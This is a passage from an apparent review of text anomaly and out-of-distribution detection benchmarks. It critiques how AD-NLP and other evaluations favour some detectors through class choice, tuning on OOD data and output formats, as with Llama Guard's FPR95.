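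Many other tests treat held-out classes as novel. Bejan, Manolache and Popescu (2023) warn in *AD-NLP* that this favours detectors that are good at one kind of anomaly. Their benchmark adds grammar, metaphor, song genre and authorship to the usual news topics. DATE averaged 90.0% on AGNews topics and 55.2% on authorship, where it scored 99.8% with Charles Darwin as the normal author but 11.0% with Walter Scott. On metaphors it scored 51.1%, while an isolation forest, a much simpler method, reached 75.3%. A topic left out of fine-tuning may also be well covered in the pretraining data, as Wu and colleagues feared.

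Tuning on OOD data is another problem, including in *AD-NLP*. Bejan and colleagues searched for the best settings of the two simplest detectors separately for each choice of normal class but gave DATE fixed settings, which favors the simple methods. The choice of PnPOOD's filter width and GOE-LLM's loss weight gave made-up outliers a similar advantage. Li and colleagues gained 10 points by using OOD data to choose features, which suggests how large such advantages can be.

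A baseline can score poorly because of its output format rather than what the model has learned. Llama Guard normally answers only "safe" or "unsafe". If it catches 80% of harmful prompts, it can reach 95% only by flagging everything, so its FPR95 is 100% however few harmless prompts it flagged before. T3 reports this figure for every toxicity benchmark. When Ganguly and colleagues instead used the probability behind Llama Guard 3's answer, its FPR95 on HatEval, a hate-speech dataset, fell from 100% to 48.6% with no change to the model.
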